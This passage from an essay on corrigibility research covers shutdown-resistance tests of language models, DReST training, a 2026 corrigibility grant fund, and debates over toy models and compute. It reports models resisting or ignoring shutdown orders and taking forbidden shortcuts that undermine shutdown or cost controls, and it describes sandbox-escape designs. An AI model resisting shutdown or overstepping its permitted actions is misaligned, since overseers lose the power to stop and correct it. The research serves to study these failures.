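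Ambiguity explains Grok 4's 67% less well than the rest of the result, because by then the prompt said what to do if the two instructions conflicted. Even where ambiguity does explain the behaviour, it isn't safe, because people in a hurry give unclear orders, and an agent that reads an unclear order to stop as permission to continue is difficult to stop.

### When shortcuts are useful

Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026) designed the tests in *Instrumental Choices* with this dispute in mind. Each of the seven office-like tasks has a clearly documented official procedure and a shortcut. Some shortcuts interfere with shutdown or cost controls, and others take someone else's money or computing time. The prompt never suggests the shortcut, and a program checks afterwards whether the agent used it.

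They tried ten models on eight versions of each task, three times each. The models took the shortcut in 86 of 1,680 runs, or 5.1%. Two Gemini models accounted for two thirds of these cases, while GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 never took the shortcut.

The eight versions are more informative than the average, because most of them change one thing at a time.

| Change to the task | Effect on how often models took the shortcut |
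|---|---|
| The official procedure can't succeed | +15.7 percentage points |
| The rules permit the shortcut | +6.2 points |
| The rules are vague | +4.8 points |
| The task is described as critical | No change |
| An existential threat is added to a critical task | −0.5 points |
| A permitted shortcut stops being useful | −7.6 points |

The last line comes closest to a direct test of instrumental reasoning. If models took shortcuts out of habit or confusion, they should take them about as often whether or not the shortcuts helped. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues found that models almost never took a shortcut that didn't help, even though the rules allowed it.

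The overall rate includes some cases that were not violations. The differences in the table imply that about 18 of the 86 cases came from versions in which the rules permitted the shortcut. In the ordinary version, where the shortcut was useful but forbidden and the official procedure worked, models took the shortcut in only 4 of 210 runs. The researchers reviewed the recordings and found that in 74 of 83 clear cases the agent had tried the official procedure first. They saw no evidence of coherent strategic planning against users' interests.

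Their sandboxes mostly ran on one processor core with 2 gigabytes of memory, because the models themselves ran on the companies' computers. Coefficient Giving, the grant-maker formerly called Open Philanthropy, supported the project.

### What the theory supplied and what it missed

Thornley arrived at DReST by asking which assumption of the shutdown theorems an agent could safely violate. Querying commercial models could not have produced it. The group knew what success would look like from the theorem about DReST's best policies. They also knew from the theory that the later tests had to include cases where influencing shutdown raises the expected score but lowers the score at every length. Without the theory, they might have been satisfied with a model that chose evenly between two coins.

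Theorists had a looser influence on the tests of commercial models. Biyani and colleagues cite the power-seeking theorems as a reason to expect resistance, but those theorems don't predict how often models will resist or distinguish one model from another. The theory is also mostly about agents that act early to prevent a shutdown request. ShutdownMod begins after the request arrives, so a model that had talked its operator out of sending one would count as fully compliant. Biyani and colleagues list this as a limitation, and also note that their models pursued goals given in the prompt, not goals acquired in training.

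The tests revealed problems that a toy model with a known reward and an unmistakable button leaves out. A real agent has to decide whether a message is an order, whether the sender is entitled to give it, and whether stopping matters more than an earlier instruction. Researchers might have thought of each of these problems without a language model, as Turner did with one, but they had to test the models to find out that Gemini was too easy to stop and Qwen too hard.

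Thorstad thinks the theory also misses a simple way agents can be willing to stop. His dog would rather eat something disgusting than leave it, but drops it when asked. An agent could likewise prefer to keep working by default and still stop when told to. The results for language models fit this reasonably well, since most models stopped most of the time when the request was clear and came from someone with authority.

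He finds the experiments less convincing as evidence about catastrophe. None of the models in Palisade's study faced a choice that would have caused serious harm. He says that the argument about existential risk requires evidence that agents would resist shutdown even when continuing would be catastrophic, and that a catastrophe would itself hinder many goals. The later tests don't provide this evidence because their tasks are ordinary software and office work. Like his criticism of the power-seeking theorems, this objection matters less to someone concerned with corrigibility in general.

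Thorstad also argues that technical solutions to the shutdown problem impose a high "safety tax", or loss of performance. Thornley's group reports that the tax is small, by which they mean that DReST agents learn quickly and collect most of the coins available at the length they choose. On the 2024 example board, an ideal ordinary agent and an ideal DReST agent both score perfectly on USEFULNESS, but the ordinary agent collects a coin worth 3 every time, while the DReST agent collects 3 half the time and 2 the other half, an average of 2.5, which is 17% less.

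The group chose that measure because rewarding total coins would teach agents to prefer longer runs. They argue that the loss would mostly disappear in the wider world, where a neutral agent would work as hard as any other while treating its chance of shutdown as fixed. But such an agent might have too little reason to protect itself from accidents. A delivery robot certain that it can't affect its own survival gains nothing, by its own standards, from waiting for a gap in the traffic. Cullen and colleagues plan to measure performance in the ordinary sense, but no one has done so yet, and neither side has shown how large the performance loss is.

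A reader on LessWrong asked whether neutral agents might build helpers that lack this neutrality. A commenter, apparently one of the researchers, conceded that POST alone does not guarantee they won't, though such an agent would not give up anything to keep its helpers secret. Holtman had also been unable to rule out unstoppable sub-agents by proof.

The group has not yet tested DReST on the models whose shutdown behaviour it measured. It trained DReST into models of 3 to 8 billion parameters, but the models it measured were much larger, and outsiders can query several of them but not retrain them. Cheap access let the group study the problem in frontier models but not try its solution there. Qwen 3.8 27B is an exception because its weights are open, and it had the highest rate of non-compliance on Terminal-Bench. Training it with DReST and repeating the ShutdownMod tests would probably take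 a larger GPU than the one used in the April paper, but not a laboratory's cluster.

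## The 2026 Corrigibility Research Fund

In mid-2026 a new fund began making small grants only for corrigibility research. By then capable language models were cheap to query, and fine-tuning a small one could cost a few dollars, so applicants had options that the 2019 grantees lacked. The fund's manager, Max Harms, also described the applications he rejected, which the Long-Term Future Fund's payout reports leave out.

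According to MIRI's page on him, Max Harms has worked at the institute since 2017, mainly on Corrigibility As Singular Target (CAST), the proposal that developers make corrigibility the central goal of an advanced AI system.

### What the fund offered

The money came from Peter McCluskey, a long-standing donor to alignment work. Lightcone Infrastructure, the non-profit behind LessWrong, held it and had the final say on each award. In *Announcing the Corrigibility Research Fund*, Harms promised at least $200,000 for 2026, about half in grants and half in prizes for finished work. He expected typical grants of $5,000 to $35,000, which might pay for a focused project, a research sabbatical or "compute for a mid-sized training run".

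Harms accepted proposals for anything from pure theory to pure experiment, but he wanted to influence the systems that companies build. He warned that he was unlikely to fund work that didn't fit with machine learning, or theory too esoteric to interest someone like Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes about AI risk. Holtman's proofs might not have met those conditions. Harms also ruled out work he expected to speed up AI capabilities noticeably.

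McCluskey had written about CAST in *Corrigibility should be an AI's only goal* (2024). He said that he and Harms both thought corrigibility was a clear enough concept for a language model to learn fairly robustly, provided its trainers understood it well. He was less sure about Harms's mathematical formula for it, which multiplies how much the agent empowers its overseer by how little impact it has. Harms considered the formula close but still wrong, and McCluskey couldn't tell whether it would clarify the idea or confuse people.

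Harms had also publicly asked for experiments. In an October 2025 interview for the 80,000 Hours podcast, he said that essentially no empirical work had followed his theoretical framework and invited collaborators to get in touch. Anyone who had followed him before the fund opened had good reason to expect he would welcome a proposal to train or test a model.

Harms was willing to pay critics too. A commenter on the fund's announcement argued that corrigible AI would give dangerous power to whoever controls it, so public work on corrigibility does more harm than good until societies can restrain the people in control. Harms answered that designers could require a whole team to agree on each command, or delay commands while a governing body reviews them. He counted research on these dangers as corrigibility research, and had already set aside prize money for a critic.

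### The first round

Applications came slowly at first. Harms had received seven emails, three about prizes, when he complained in the comments that people were "shoehorning" corrigibility into their existing work. By the deadline of 23 August he had over 100 applications, for sums between $1,000 and $300,000. The median request was $25,000 among the roughly 84% of applicants who named a figure. He rated about three quarters of the applications as not promising.

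Eight applicants received $132,000 between them, under 6% of the $2.4 million or more that people had asked for.

| Recipient | Sum | Project | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ian Kahn | $35,000 | A corrigibility benchmark, and training open-weight models with corrigibility as their only target | Fine-tuning and testing language models |
| Jared Glover | $20,000 | Mapping how models represent corrigibility in their activations | Testing language models |
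| Florian Dietz | $20,000 | Training models to flag their own misbehaviour through a separate channel | Fine-tuning language models |
| Ben Saudek | $3,000 | Training a model to be corrigible and seeing how far the lesson generalises | Fine-tuning language models |
| Nick R. | $1,500 | Simulated cases where an AI overrides people for the sake of their welfare | Testing language models |
| Alfaxad Eyembe | $12,500 | Games about correcting an AI | Games |
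| Xuanyi Wang and Shuo Li Liu | $20,000 | A mathematical definition of corrigibility and proofs of what follows from it | Formal proof |
| Rubi Hudson | $20,000 | A research group studying agents' predictions and, later, reversible actions | Other |

Five of the eight projects fine-tune or test language models, and received $79,500, or 60% of the money. Some projects revisit earlier ideas. Glover plans to use steering vectors, much as Turner's team did with GPT-2-XL, and Hudson's work on reversible actions addresses the problem that AUP and relative reachability tackled in gridworlds.

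Kahn and Saudek both plan to train an open-weight model to be corrigible, but Kahn's grant is nearly twelve times as large. Kahn is also building a benchmark and wants to work on corrigibility full time, while Saudek is an undergraduate. At an assumed dollar an hour, $3,000 would rent a graphics processor for four months, so most of the difference probably pays for Kahn's time. For researchers who need more computing, Thinking Machines' *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) offers up to $50,000 in credits for Tinker, the company's fine-tuning service, for safety research on open-weight models. That is more than Harms expected to give anyone in total.

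### What applicants left out

Many applicants wanted to test current models for incorrigible behaviour. Harms finds this easy and not very interesting, because anyone can set up a situation where a model misbehaves. He values experiments on existing systems when researchers design them to learn more than whether a model can misbehave. Many people also took corrigibility to mean obeying orders or shutting down on request, while he sees it as a broad disposition that includes pointing out one's own flaws and preferring straightforward plans.

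He listed three promising approaches that almost nobody had proposed: philosophical work, formalising corrigibility mathematically, and studying how corrigibility relates to the welfare of AI systems. None of them requires much computing power to begin.

Harms also named nine runners-up he had seriously considered and hoped others would fund, and they fit his description. Judging by their titles, most of the projects involve measuring or training AI models, such as an evaluation of corrigibility in long-running research agents. One is a survey of what lay people think corrigibility means, and none is obviously a proof.

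### Set against 2019

Harms's eight grantees received almost the same total as the five people the Long-Term Future Fund supported in April 2019 to do or learn technical safety research.

| | April 2019 | First round, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Grants | 5 | 8 |
| Total | $130,000 | $132,000 |
| Median grant | $30,000 | $20,000 |
| Theory | $120,000 (92%) | $20,000 to $40,000 (15% to 30%) |
| Machine learning | $10,000 (8%) | $79,500 (60%) |

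The range for theory in 2026 depends on whether Hudson's group counts. The grants had not grown since 2019, while American prices had risen by more than a quarter, so each grant bought less time. A bigger budget for each researcher therefore can't explain the move to language models.

Cheaper computing could explain the difference between 2019 and 2026, but so could the lack of a suitable model to study in 2019. Models became both cheaper and more capable over those seven years, so this comparison cannot separate the effects of the two changes.

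The fund provides better evidence about the role of training and taste. In 2019 Kunapuli and Srinivasan, who came from technology start-ups, proposed conceptual research. Glover, who founded a robotics company in 2014, proposed to measure the insides of language models. Saudek studies mathematics and philosophy and had spent the summer on purely theoretical questions about corrigibility, so Harms was a little shocked when he applied to train a model. These are only four people, but their backgrounds were poor predictors of their methods. Harms funded Saudek partly in the hope that he would keep thinking about theory, much as Habryka had hoped for theory when he funded Skalse's machine learning projects.

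MIRI had a strong influence on both funders' choices. In 2019 its researchers were to judge the Long-Term Future Fund's three "deconfusion" projects, and in 2026 Harms, a MIRI researcher, picked mostly experiments while complaining that he saw too little theory. This suggests that the change came more from applicants than from funders, although Harms's emphasis on real systems may have put some theorists off. A different funder might also have chosen differently from the same applicants. The Long-Term Future Fund had several managers and covered far more than corrigibility, while Harms chose alone, subject to Lightcone's approval.

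Harms's preferences probably also tilted the grants away from language models. He is very averse to funding research on AI capabilities, and moderately averse to funding work that a company like Anthropic would be eager to hire someone to do. Glover's first proposal looked to him like the generic research Anthropic was already doing, and he warmed to it only after they discussed how to focus it on corrigibility. The eight grants may therefore understate how many applicants wanted to study language models. Fear of speeding up AI evidently didn't limit these applicants to theory, even though Harms shared that fear.

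The field had also grown. Bergal and colleagues report that the Long-Term Future Fund made 327 grants between January 2022 and April 2023, with an acceptance rate of 37.4%. Harms accepted fewer than one applicant in twelve and rejected people he thought deserved money. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, received more than 800 applications from 42 countries for the first round of its Alignment Project, which pays for people's time and for compute. Because many more people were seeking grants and there were much larger funds to approach, Harms's applicants may differ from those who applied to the Long-Term Future Fund in 2019. Established theorists in particular may have had better funding options.

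### Help from AI

AI tools made small experiments easier. Turner had relied on collaborators who could program, whereas an undergraduate can now plan to fine-tune a model for $3,000. Coding assistants probably account for some of that change. Harms didn't much mind signs of AI-written code in a working prototype, though he counted AI-written prose against an applicant. If coding help matters this much, the shift since 2019 is partly evidence that researchers had lacked engineers as well as money for computing.

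The same tools can also inflate the number of experimental proposals. Harms found that applications written by language models often listed counts of runs and successes where he wanted insight, and that many were alike. Someone with no particular interest in corrigibility could spend a few minutes having an assistant draft a plausible plan to test a few models. Some of the apparent enthusiasm for such tests may therefore be shallow.

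Harms also used AI in his own decisions. After rating the applications himself, he had Claude, Anthropic's language model, assess 93 of them using an early draft of his criteria. Its ratings matched his 73% of the time, and Harms pointed out that rating every application "Not Promising" would have matched more often. Claude often counted it in an applicant's favour when their technical claims matched code that it could run. Harms thought this was beside the point, since the fraud he worried about was people feigning an interest in corrigibility. A busier funder who trusted such a screener would tend to favour experiments over philosophy, because a philosophical argument has no code to check.

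### Do cheap experiments now choose the questions?

Toy models may have led researchers to convenient questions, and cheap experiments may do the same, since anyone with an account at a model provider can count how often a model refuses to stop. Philosophy needed no more equipment in 2026 than in 2019, yet almost nobody offered to do any. This is what we would expect if cheap experiments were drawing people away from it.

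Such counts could settle conceptual questions by accident. In *Should Corrigibility Edge Cases Provoke Shutdown?*, Harms (2026) asks what a corrigible agent should do if it watches its human overseer die. In his original account of CAST, the agent would normally finish any order it was carrying out, leave a note if that might help, and shut down. He now thinks it should stop acting but keep listening, because people can more easily correct a mistaken agent if it still hears them. A test that rewards every shutdown would give the agent he now favors a lower score.

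Kahn will have to make decisions of this kind for his benchmark, in which a language model scores behaviour against human-written rubrics. McCluskey worried in 2024 that people who try to describe corrigibility come up with different concepts, many of which he doubted would work. Kahn and Saudek could each succeed in training a "corrigible" model and still have trained for different things. Philosophical work would help them most before they write their training data.

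Harms's taste does not settle what is worth testing, though, since ShutdownMod exposed differences between models that no theorem had predicted. Harms himself discussed *Agents Gone ROGUE* in his September prize announcement. This benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University gives agents ordinary computer tasks and then makes finishing the task conflict with accepting correction. He seems to object less to testing current models than to proposals that do so without a further question to answer.

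Theory did better in the prizes than in the grants. Harms (2026), in *Corrigibility Prizes for Existing Work*, announced $48,000 in awards on top of the $27,000 he had awarded in July. Hudson won $14,000 for a formal paper that Harms called perhaps the clearest advance of the past year, though he saw no huge leaps. Hudson describes a way to turn nearly any goal into a corrigible version without losing performance, using predictions of the reward an agent would receive if it could block changes to its goals without penalty. Holtman's correction term also relies on estimates of future reward. With the grant to the research group, Hudson's share comes to $34,000, almost as much as Kahn's. So people were still producing formal work on corrigibility in 2026, and Harms paid well for it, but few applicants proposed new formal work.

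Harms published his complaints before the second round closed on 31 October, so applicants could respond to them. If more of them proposed theory, that would suggest that a funder's stated preferences can change what people offer to do. Some of those proposals would be insincere, and Harms worried, as Habryka had in 2019, that publishing his views made him easier to game. Applications for the second round went through *Lightcone Commons*, a platform that expected to handle about $20 million in grants from various donors in its own first round, so a proposal that Harms declined might still be funded there. He does not appear to have announced any second-round grants by early December 2026.

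## What the cases share, where they differ, and the dispute over toy models

The 2026 grants are the last of the cases. The table has one line for each case, sorted by how much compute people had and which method they chose.

| Compute | Toy model or theory | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| **Little** | Four of the five technical researchers the Long-Term Future Fund backed in April 2019 | Turner's team steering GPT-2-XL, 2023 |
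| **Little** | Turner's gridworlds and power-seeking theorems, 2018–2022 | Thornley's group fine-tuning and testing language models, 2026 |
| **Little** | Holtman's proofs, 2019–2021 | Five of the eight corrigibility grants, 2026 |
| **Little** | Thornley's coin-collecting boards, 2024 | |
| **Ample** | DeepMind's test boards and relative reachability, 2017–2018 | Turner at Google DeepMind, from late 2023 |
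| **Ample** | Krakovna and Kramar's extension of the theorems, 2023 | |

GPT-2-XL is "large" only in a loose sense, since GPT-3 has more than a hundred times as many parameters. Turner and Holtman both count as having "little" computing power, though Turner's department had graphics cards and Holtman paid for everything himself.

Everyone in the table who used a large model with little compute did so in 2023 or later, when access was cheap. The compute explanation predicts this, but not that people at DeepMind would choose small boards and proofs. However, the DeepMind examples are not fully independent of each other, because they come from one laboratory and Krakovna worked on most of them. Richard Ngo, who left DeepMind to study philosophy on a grant, is a separate example.

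### Checking the rival causes

If researchers used toy models because no suitable large model existed, the date of their work should matter more than their budget. The cases up to 2022 fit this well. DeepMind and Oregon State both used small boards in 2018. The cases include no laboratory that tested a language model for corrigibility between 2019 and 2021, when laboratories had capable models and most outsiders did not. The compute explanation predicts such tests, but their absence is weak evidence against it because a set of cases about independent researchers could easily miss them. The lack of a suitable model explains much less after ChatGPT appeared. Krakovna and Kramar still wrote proofs in 2023, and Thornley's group started with a gridworld in 2024.

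Funders' preferences explain these research choices less than one might expect. Habryka funded impact-measure research he doubted and later funded Turner's experiments. Harms wanted more theory but mostly received offers to test models. Holtman had no funder and few readers. Readers may have influenced Turner, who admits to worrying about upvotes and criticism, but he is the only researcher in the table who describes this pressure.

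Researchers' training does not predict their method well, as the backgrounds of the 2019 and 2026 grantees show. Their tastes predict it better. Holtman preferred systems whose safety he could see in the design, and Turner enjoyed proving theorems. But taste can explain any choice, since we can say of anyone who chose theory that they liked theory. Turner's change of method is more informative, because it came before he had access to a laboratory's computers.

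Fear of speeding up AI is the explanation with the least support. Habryka and Harms both had this fear but still funded machine learning projects. None of the researchers in the table gave it as their reason for doing theory. People who held back for this reason may also have published less, so the lack of such statements doesn't rule it out.

### A direct obstacle, or one reason among several

A shortage of compute clearly held back experiments that researchers wanted to run in only a few of the cases. At the Cambridge laboratory that Krueger was joining, students had too few graphics processors for the experiments they wanted. Cullen and colleagues searched fewer settings than they would have liked. Thornley's group can't retrain the commercial models it tested, although a grant wouldn't solve that, because the companies keep the weights. There is no sign that Turner or Holtman gave up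 a planned large experiment for lack of compute.

Limited compute can also affect which experiments people think of in the first place. A student who knows that grants are about the size of a modest salary may learn to look for problems that fit on a laptop, and after a few years this habit could feel like research taste. In *Resource Democratization*, Gelles, Kinoshita and colleagues (2024) quote an AI researcher who would love more compute but is "intentionally choosing the projects where I'm not blocked by these things", and who thought there were several lifetimes' worth of such projects.

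For a researcher like this, limited compute is one of several reasons and is hard to separate from the others. The researcher in the survey noticed the choice, but others may not. The cases therefore give good reason to doubt that limited compute directly stopped Turner from running experiments, but much less reason to doubt that it shaped which projects he considered sensible.

### People the cases leave out

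The table includes only people who stayed in the field long enough to publish or win a grant. It would omit someone who wanted to train large models in 2019, found no money and took a job at a software company. Scarce compute would have affected that person most, so leaving such people out makes compute look less important than it was.

Others may have joined a laboratory because it had the computers they needed. They would count as well-equipped researchers using large models, even though they gave up independence because they lacked compute. Gelles and colleagues found that people who used more compute were more likely to call it an important factor in leaving academia.

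Choosing cases by topic can create the opposite error. Corrigibility was an abstract subject in 2019 and probably attracted people who liked abstract work. The cases exclude independent researchers with equally small budgets who trained small networks to study other safety problems. Including them would make independent safety research look less theoretical and weaken the claim that a small budget leads to theory.

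### Scarce compute in machine learning at large

There is far more data on machine learning as a whole than on the handful of corrigibility researchers. In *The De-democratization of AI*, Ahmed and Wahed (2020) used the term "compute divide" for the gap between large firms and less prestigious universities. They studied 171,394 papers from 57 computer science conferences and found that large technology firms and elite universities increased their participation in the major AI conferences after deep learning took off in 2012.

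*The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues, 2024) examined 650 notable models. Among the quarter that used the most compute for their time, academic laboratories built about 65% in the early 2010s and about 10% in the early 2020s.

They also looked for an effect on topics, using about 1.2 million publications in the 25 largest subfields of machine learning. Between 2012 and 2021, a 10% rise in the use of terms such as "GPU" and "large-scale" in a subfield's abstracts was associated with a 1.73% fall in the share of papers by academics alone. In language modelling the fall was 2.76%. This is a correlation, and firms had commercial reasons to enter those subfields. Their arrival would lower that share even if no academic changed topic.

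Besiroglu and colleagues also report that academics increasingly worked on models that firms had trained and released. Google released BERT, a language model that fills in missing words, in 2018. The number of NeurIPS conference papers that studied BERT or related models more than tripled between 2019 and 2021, to 65.

A shortage of compute does not by itself lead people to theory. While Turner was proving theorems, many other researchers who could not train a large model were experimenting on small ready-made ones. A corrigibility researcher could reply that a program for filling in missing words has no goals and can't resist shutdown, so there was nothing to study. That is reasonable, but on that account the obstacle was the lack of a suitable model rather than of compute.

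Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues (2024), in *$100K or 100 Days*, asked 50 academic researchers at 35 institutions what computing equipment they had. Most could use between one and eight graphics processors for days at a time, and 85% had no budget for cloud computing. Two thirds rated their satisfaction with their university's cluster 3 out of 5 or lower. Most used their processors to fine-tune models, run them or train small ones, and 17% had pre-trained a model with under a billion parameters. Pre-training is the first and most expensive stage of training. The sample was small and recruited through social media, Slack channels and word of mouth, so it may overrepresent people with complaints.

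Khandelwal and colleagues then checked whether academics were right to think they couldn't pre-train models. The original developers of Pythia-1B, a language model with a billion parameters, had used 64 processors for three days. Khandelwal and colleagues timed a few training steps and extrapolated to estimate that four A100 processors could do the same job in 18 days with better settings. Some groups had apparently ruled out experiments they could have run, partly because they didn't know how much computing the experiments required. Independent researchers who never asked a funder for compute may have made a similar mistake.

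Gelles and colleagues ran a larger survey in 2022, before ChatGPT appeared, and received 410 complete and 123 partial responses from AI researchers in the United States. When asked about their most significant recent project, 90% said specialised knowledge, talent or skills had been very or extremely important to its success, and 52% said the same of large amounts of compute. If their budget doubled, 52% would first hire researchers or engineers, while about a fifth would first buy compute. These answers fit the original claim about engineers better than the one about machines.

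Compute still affected their plans. Over the previous two years, 76% had at least sometimes revised a project because they had too little, but 43% had never rejected a project for that reason. A shortage seems to shrink projects more often than it prevents them. The people who used the most compute were also the most worried about getting enough. Gelles and colleagues suggest this may be self-selection, since people who choose compute-heavy methods will notice a shortage more. The survey also shares a limitation with the cases, because it reached only people who still worked on AI.

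Hao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research*, examined 5,889 foundation model papers that eight conferences accepted between 2022 and 2024, and surveyed 229 first authors. Foundation models are large general-purpose models that others adapt. The median accepted paper used four graphics processors. Studies of pre-training used significantly more than studies that fine-tuned or ran existing models, but use did not differ significantly between subject areas or between methods.

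This suggests that scarce compute keeps people away from pre-training without much affecting what else they do with large models. The data can't show whether scarcity leads people to theory, because Hao and colleagues sorted methods into algorithms, datasets, empirical studies and software toolkits, with no category for theory. A researcher who gave up on foundation models and proved theorems about MDPs would not be in their sample.

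Chen, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact*, did find differences between topics. They collected 13,921 papers from three language-processing conferences between 2020 and 2025, of which 5,360 gave both the type and the number of processors. Papers on AI agents, code and language modelling generally reported more powerful equipment than papers on syntax or discourse. The 2025 study could easily have missed such differences because 86% of its papers fell into one broad category, whereas Chen and colleagues divided the field into 29 topics. Neither study shows whether people with little hardware avoid research on agents or whether that research needs more hardware.

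Chen and colleagues also found that from 2020 to 2023, the best-equipped fifth of papers had 84% to 90% of the reported computing capability each year, but received only 27% to 32% of the citations. A tenfold increase in capability was associated with a rise of about 3.5 percentage points in a paper's citation ranking. Papers with modest equipment could evidently still get attention, although citations may miss importance.

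None of these studies looks at AI safety separately, and independent researchers hardly appear in them. Hao and colleagues put them in a group with hospitals and other organisations that produced 239 papers, under 4% of the total. In *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?*, Allen and Taufer (2026) worry that university staff pursue research that is fundable instead of what they think most important. It is still unclear how common this is, and they call for surveys and interviews to find out. Their figures on academic hardware come from 2024.

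### The argument for simplifying

People disagree about whether the results from toy models were worthwhile. Turner made a case for these models in his 2020 post *Problem relaxation as a tactic*. He advises researchers who are stuck to remove constraints until they can make some progress on the problem but still find it a little confusing. He says all his favourite research ideas came from doing this.

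AUP is his main example. In spring 2018 he had convinced himself that no impact measure could work cleanly. An AI penalised for every broken vase would try to stop people from breaking vases, while one penalised only for damage that counted as its own fault might blackmail people into breaking them. That summer he tried making the problem easier. He imagined having unlimited computing power, but he was still confused. Then he imagined that designers could write down exactly what people value, which let him define impact as the loss of one's ability to achieve those values. Since nobody can really write them down, he tried penalising changes in the ability to achieve *any* goal, which led to the AUP formula.

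Turner's story bears on the compute explanation because he imagined having unlimited computing power and it didn't help, since he didn't yet know what he wanted to compute. He compares this with chess, where Claude Shannon described a program that would play perfectly on an infinitely fast computer, decades before real machines could beat the best players. Turner argues that people who can't solve a problem even with infinite computing power are confused about the problem, and certainly can't solve it with less.

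The power-seeking theorems began in a similar way. In spring 2019 Turner couldn't explain why agents with different goals would seek the same things. He made progress when he stopped thinking about the general case and drew environments with only a few states. Half a year later he had a theory that explained much of the pattern.

The cases show other advantages of toy models. A small board can isolate a cause, as when Turner's group found which version of AUP would leave an off-switch alone, and DeepMind could easily repeat the test. A proof can expose a flaw that training might never reveal, as Holtman found with virtual self-sabotage. Researchers can also develop concepts before anyone needs them. Thornley's group already had the theorem about DReST when it began training language models.

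### The argument for working on real models

Turner adds that the simplified problem must keep part of the original difficulty. Gridworlds can fail this test, as Ajeya Cotra's 2021 proposal to fine-tune large models on tasks with no simple score helps to show. DeepMind's gridworlds have a simple score, the hidden performance function, which researchers can always use to judge a new method. Someone could refine impact measures on these gridworlds for years without asking how people would recognise bad behaviour in a task they can't score.

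Theorists can publish proofs without testing their assumptions. Turner spent several years expecting general AI to come from robotics and reinforcement learning, and nothing in his theorems could have shown that he was wrong. Trained systems can produce results their designers didn't expect. The SafeLife experiments, for example, reversed his gridworld finding about how many auxiliary goals to use.

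Theorists are also rewarded for finishing things. A mathematician knows when a proof is complete but may never find out whether the theorem matters. Turner later regretted returning to well-defined problems because he found them comfortable. Cotra's proposal reduces this risk somewhat, since researchers trying to make a real model more helpful can discover that their method doesn't work.

Defenders of toy models can answer that experiments on language models rest on untested assumptions too. A researcher who interrupts a coding agent with a message has to assume that the agent's reaction indicates how a far more capable system would behave with much more at stake. Researchers who use large models can also still choose work that is easy to finish, a complaint Harms made about many of the applications he received in 2026. And researchers had no suitable models before about 2019, as Cotra conceded,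 so waiting for them would have meant doing nothing until then.

Critics can reply that theorists had years to find the faults in their own work and often didn't. Thorstad published his Dreamland objection to the power-seeking theorems more than six years after Turner and his co-authors first posted their results, although the objection required no equipment. Experiments might not have exposed this fault any sooner, since it concerns how to count possible goals. Experiments would have been more useful for checking whether training gives a network a goal at all.

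A commenter on Turner's post gives advice that both sides could accept: researchers should alternate between asking whether they could solve a problem under some assumption and asking whether that assumption is justified. Progress on the second question was very uneven across the cases. Turner's group took AUP from small boards to SafeLife in 16 months. Krakovna and Kramar relaxed an assumption of the power-seeking theorems after more than three years, with another proof. Holtman never tested whether a learning agent could estimate his correction term accurately enough. With experiments on real models, the opposite risk is that a researcher keeps adjusting a model without ever working out what would count as a solution.

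### Theory when experiments are cheap

Purely theoretical work continued after access to capable models became cheap. *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (Conitzer, 2026) proposes giving an AI system the main goal of switching itself off, with its ordinary task as a secondary goal. Conitzer credits the idea partly to earlier authors. The system should do its task if it is too weak to reach its off-switch, but should reach the switch and use it if it is capable enough to be dangerous.

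Conitzer, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, imagines two sandboxes, or closed computing environments, one inside the other. The outer one is as strong as possible, while the inner one is deliberately weak and has the off-switch just outside it. Designers try to ensure that a system with any worrying ability could use it to escape the inner sandbox. For example, they could set up a public website that shuts the system down as soon as the system visits it. A system that gained unrestricted access to the internet could then immediately achieve its main goal, being shut down, and would have no reason to do anything else with that access.

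He gives an informal theorem that developers using this scheme will never build a dangerous system. It needs four assumptions:

- For every dangerous level of ability, a lower level is already enough to escape the inner sandbox.
- Developers test a system between those two levels before they build a dangerous one.
- That system escapes and presses the button immediately.
- The developers then stop building more capable systems.

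Suppose a single number measures ability, the inner sandbox opens at 3, and systems are dangerous at 7 or above. Developers who plan systems at levels 2, 5 and 8 will see the level 5 system switch itself off and will never build the level 8 one, but developers who jump from 2 to 8 get no warning. Real systems have many abilities, so Conitzer uses a list of numbers, and the designers have to anticipate every dangerous combination.

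Conitzer calls these assumptions strong and says he states them to show how hard it is to make the scheme foolproof. He could not use a bigger computer to find out whether developers would stop after a warning, or whether they had thought of every dangerous ability, so the lack of experiments matters little for these questions.

The assumption that the system will press the button immediately is easier to investigate. Conitzer worries that a system trained to complete every objective might delay shutdown until it finished its secondary task. He also thinks a current language model might spend all its time trying to escape instead of working. Researchers could put such a model in a weak sandbox with a button and a task, and record what it does.

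Conitzer reports no test of this kind and doesn't explain why. Cost seems an unlikely reason, since he works at a university laboratory with charitable funding, and even the 63,000 tests in ShutdownMod probably cost only a few thousand dollars. If current models often ignored the button or delayed pressing it, Conitzer would know that his proposal needed work on training as well as on sandboxes. Reliable pressing by current models, however, would not prove that much more capable models would do the same.
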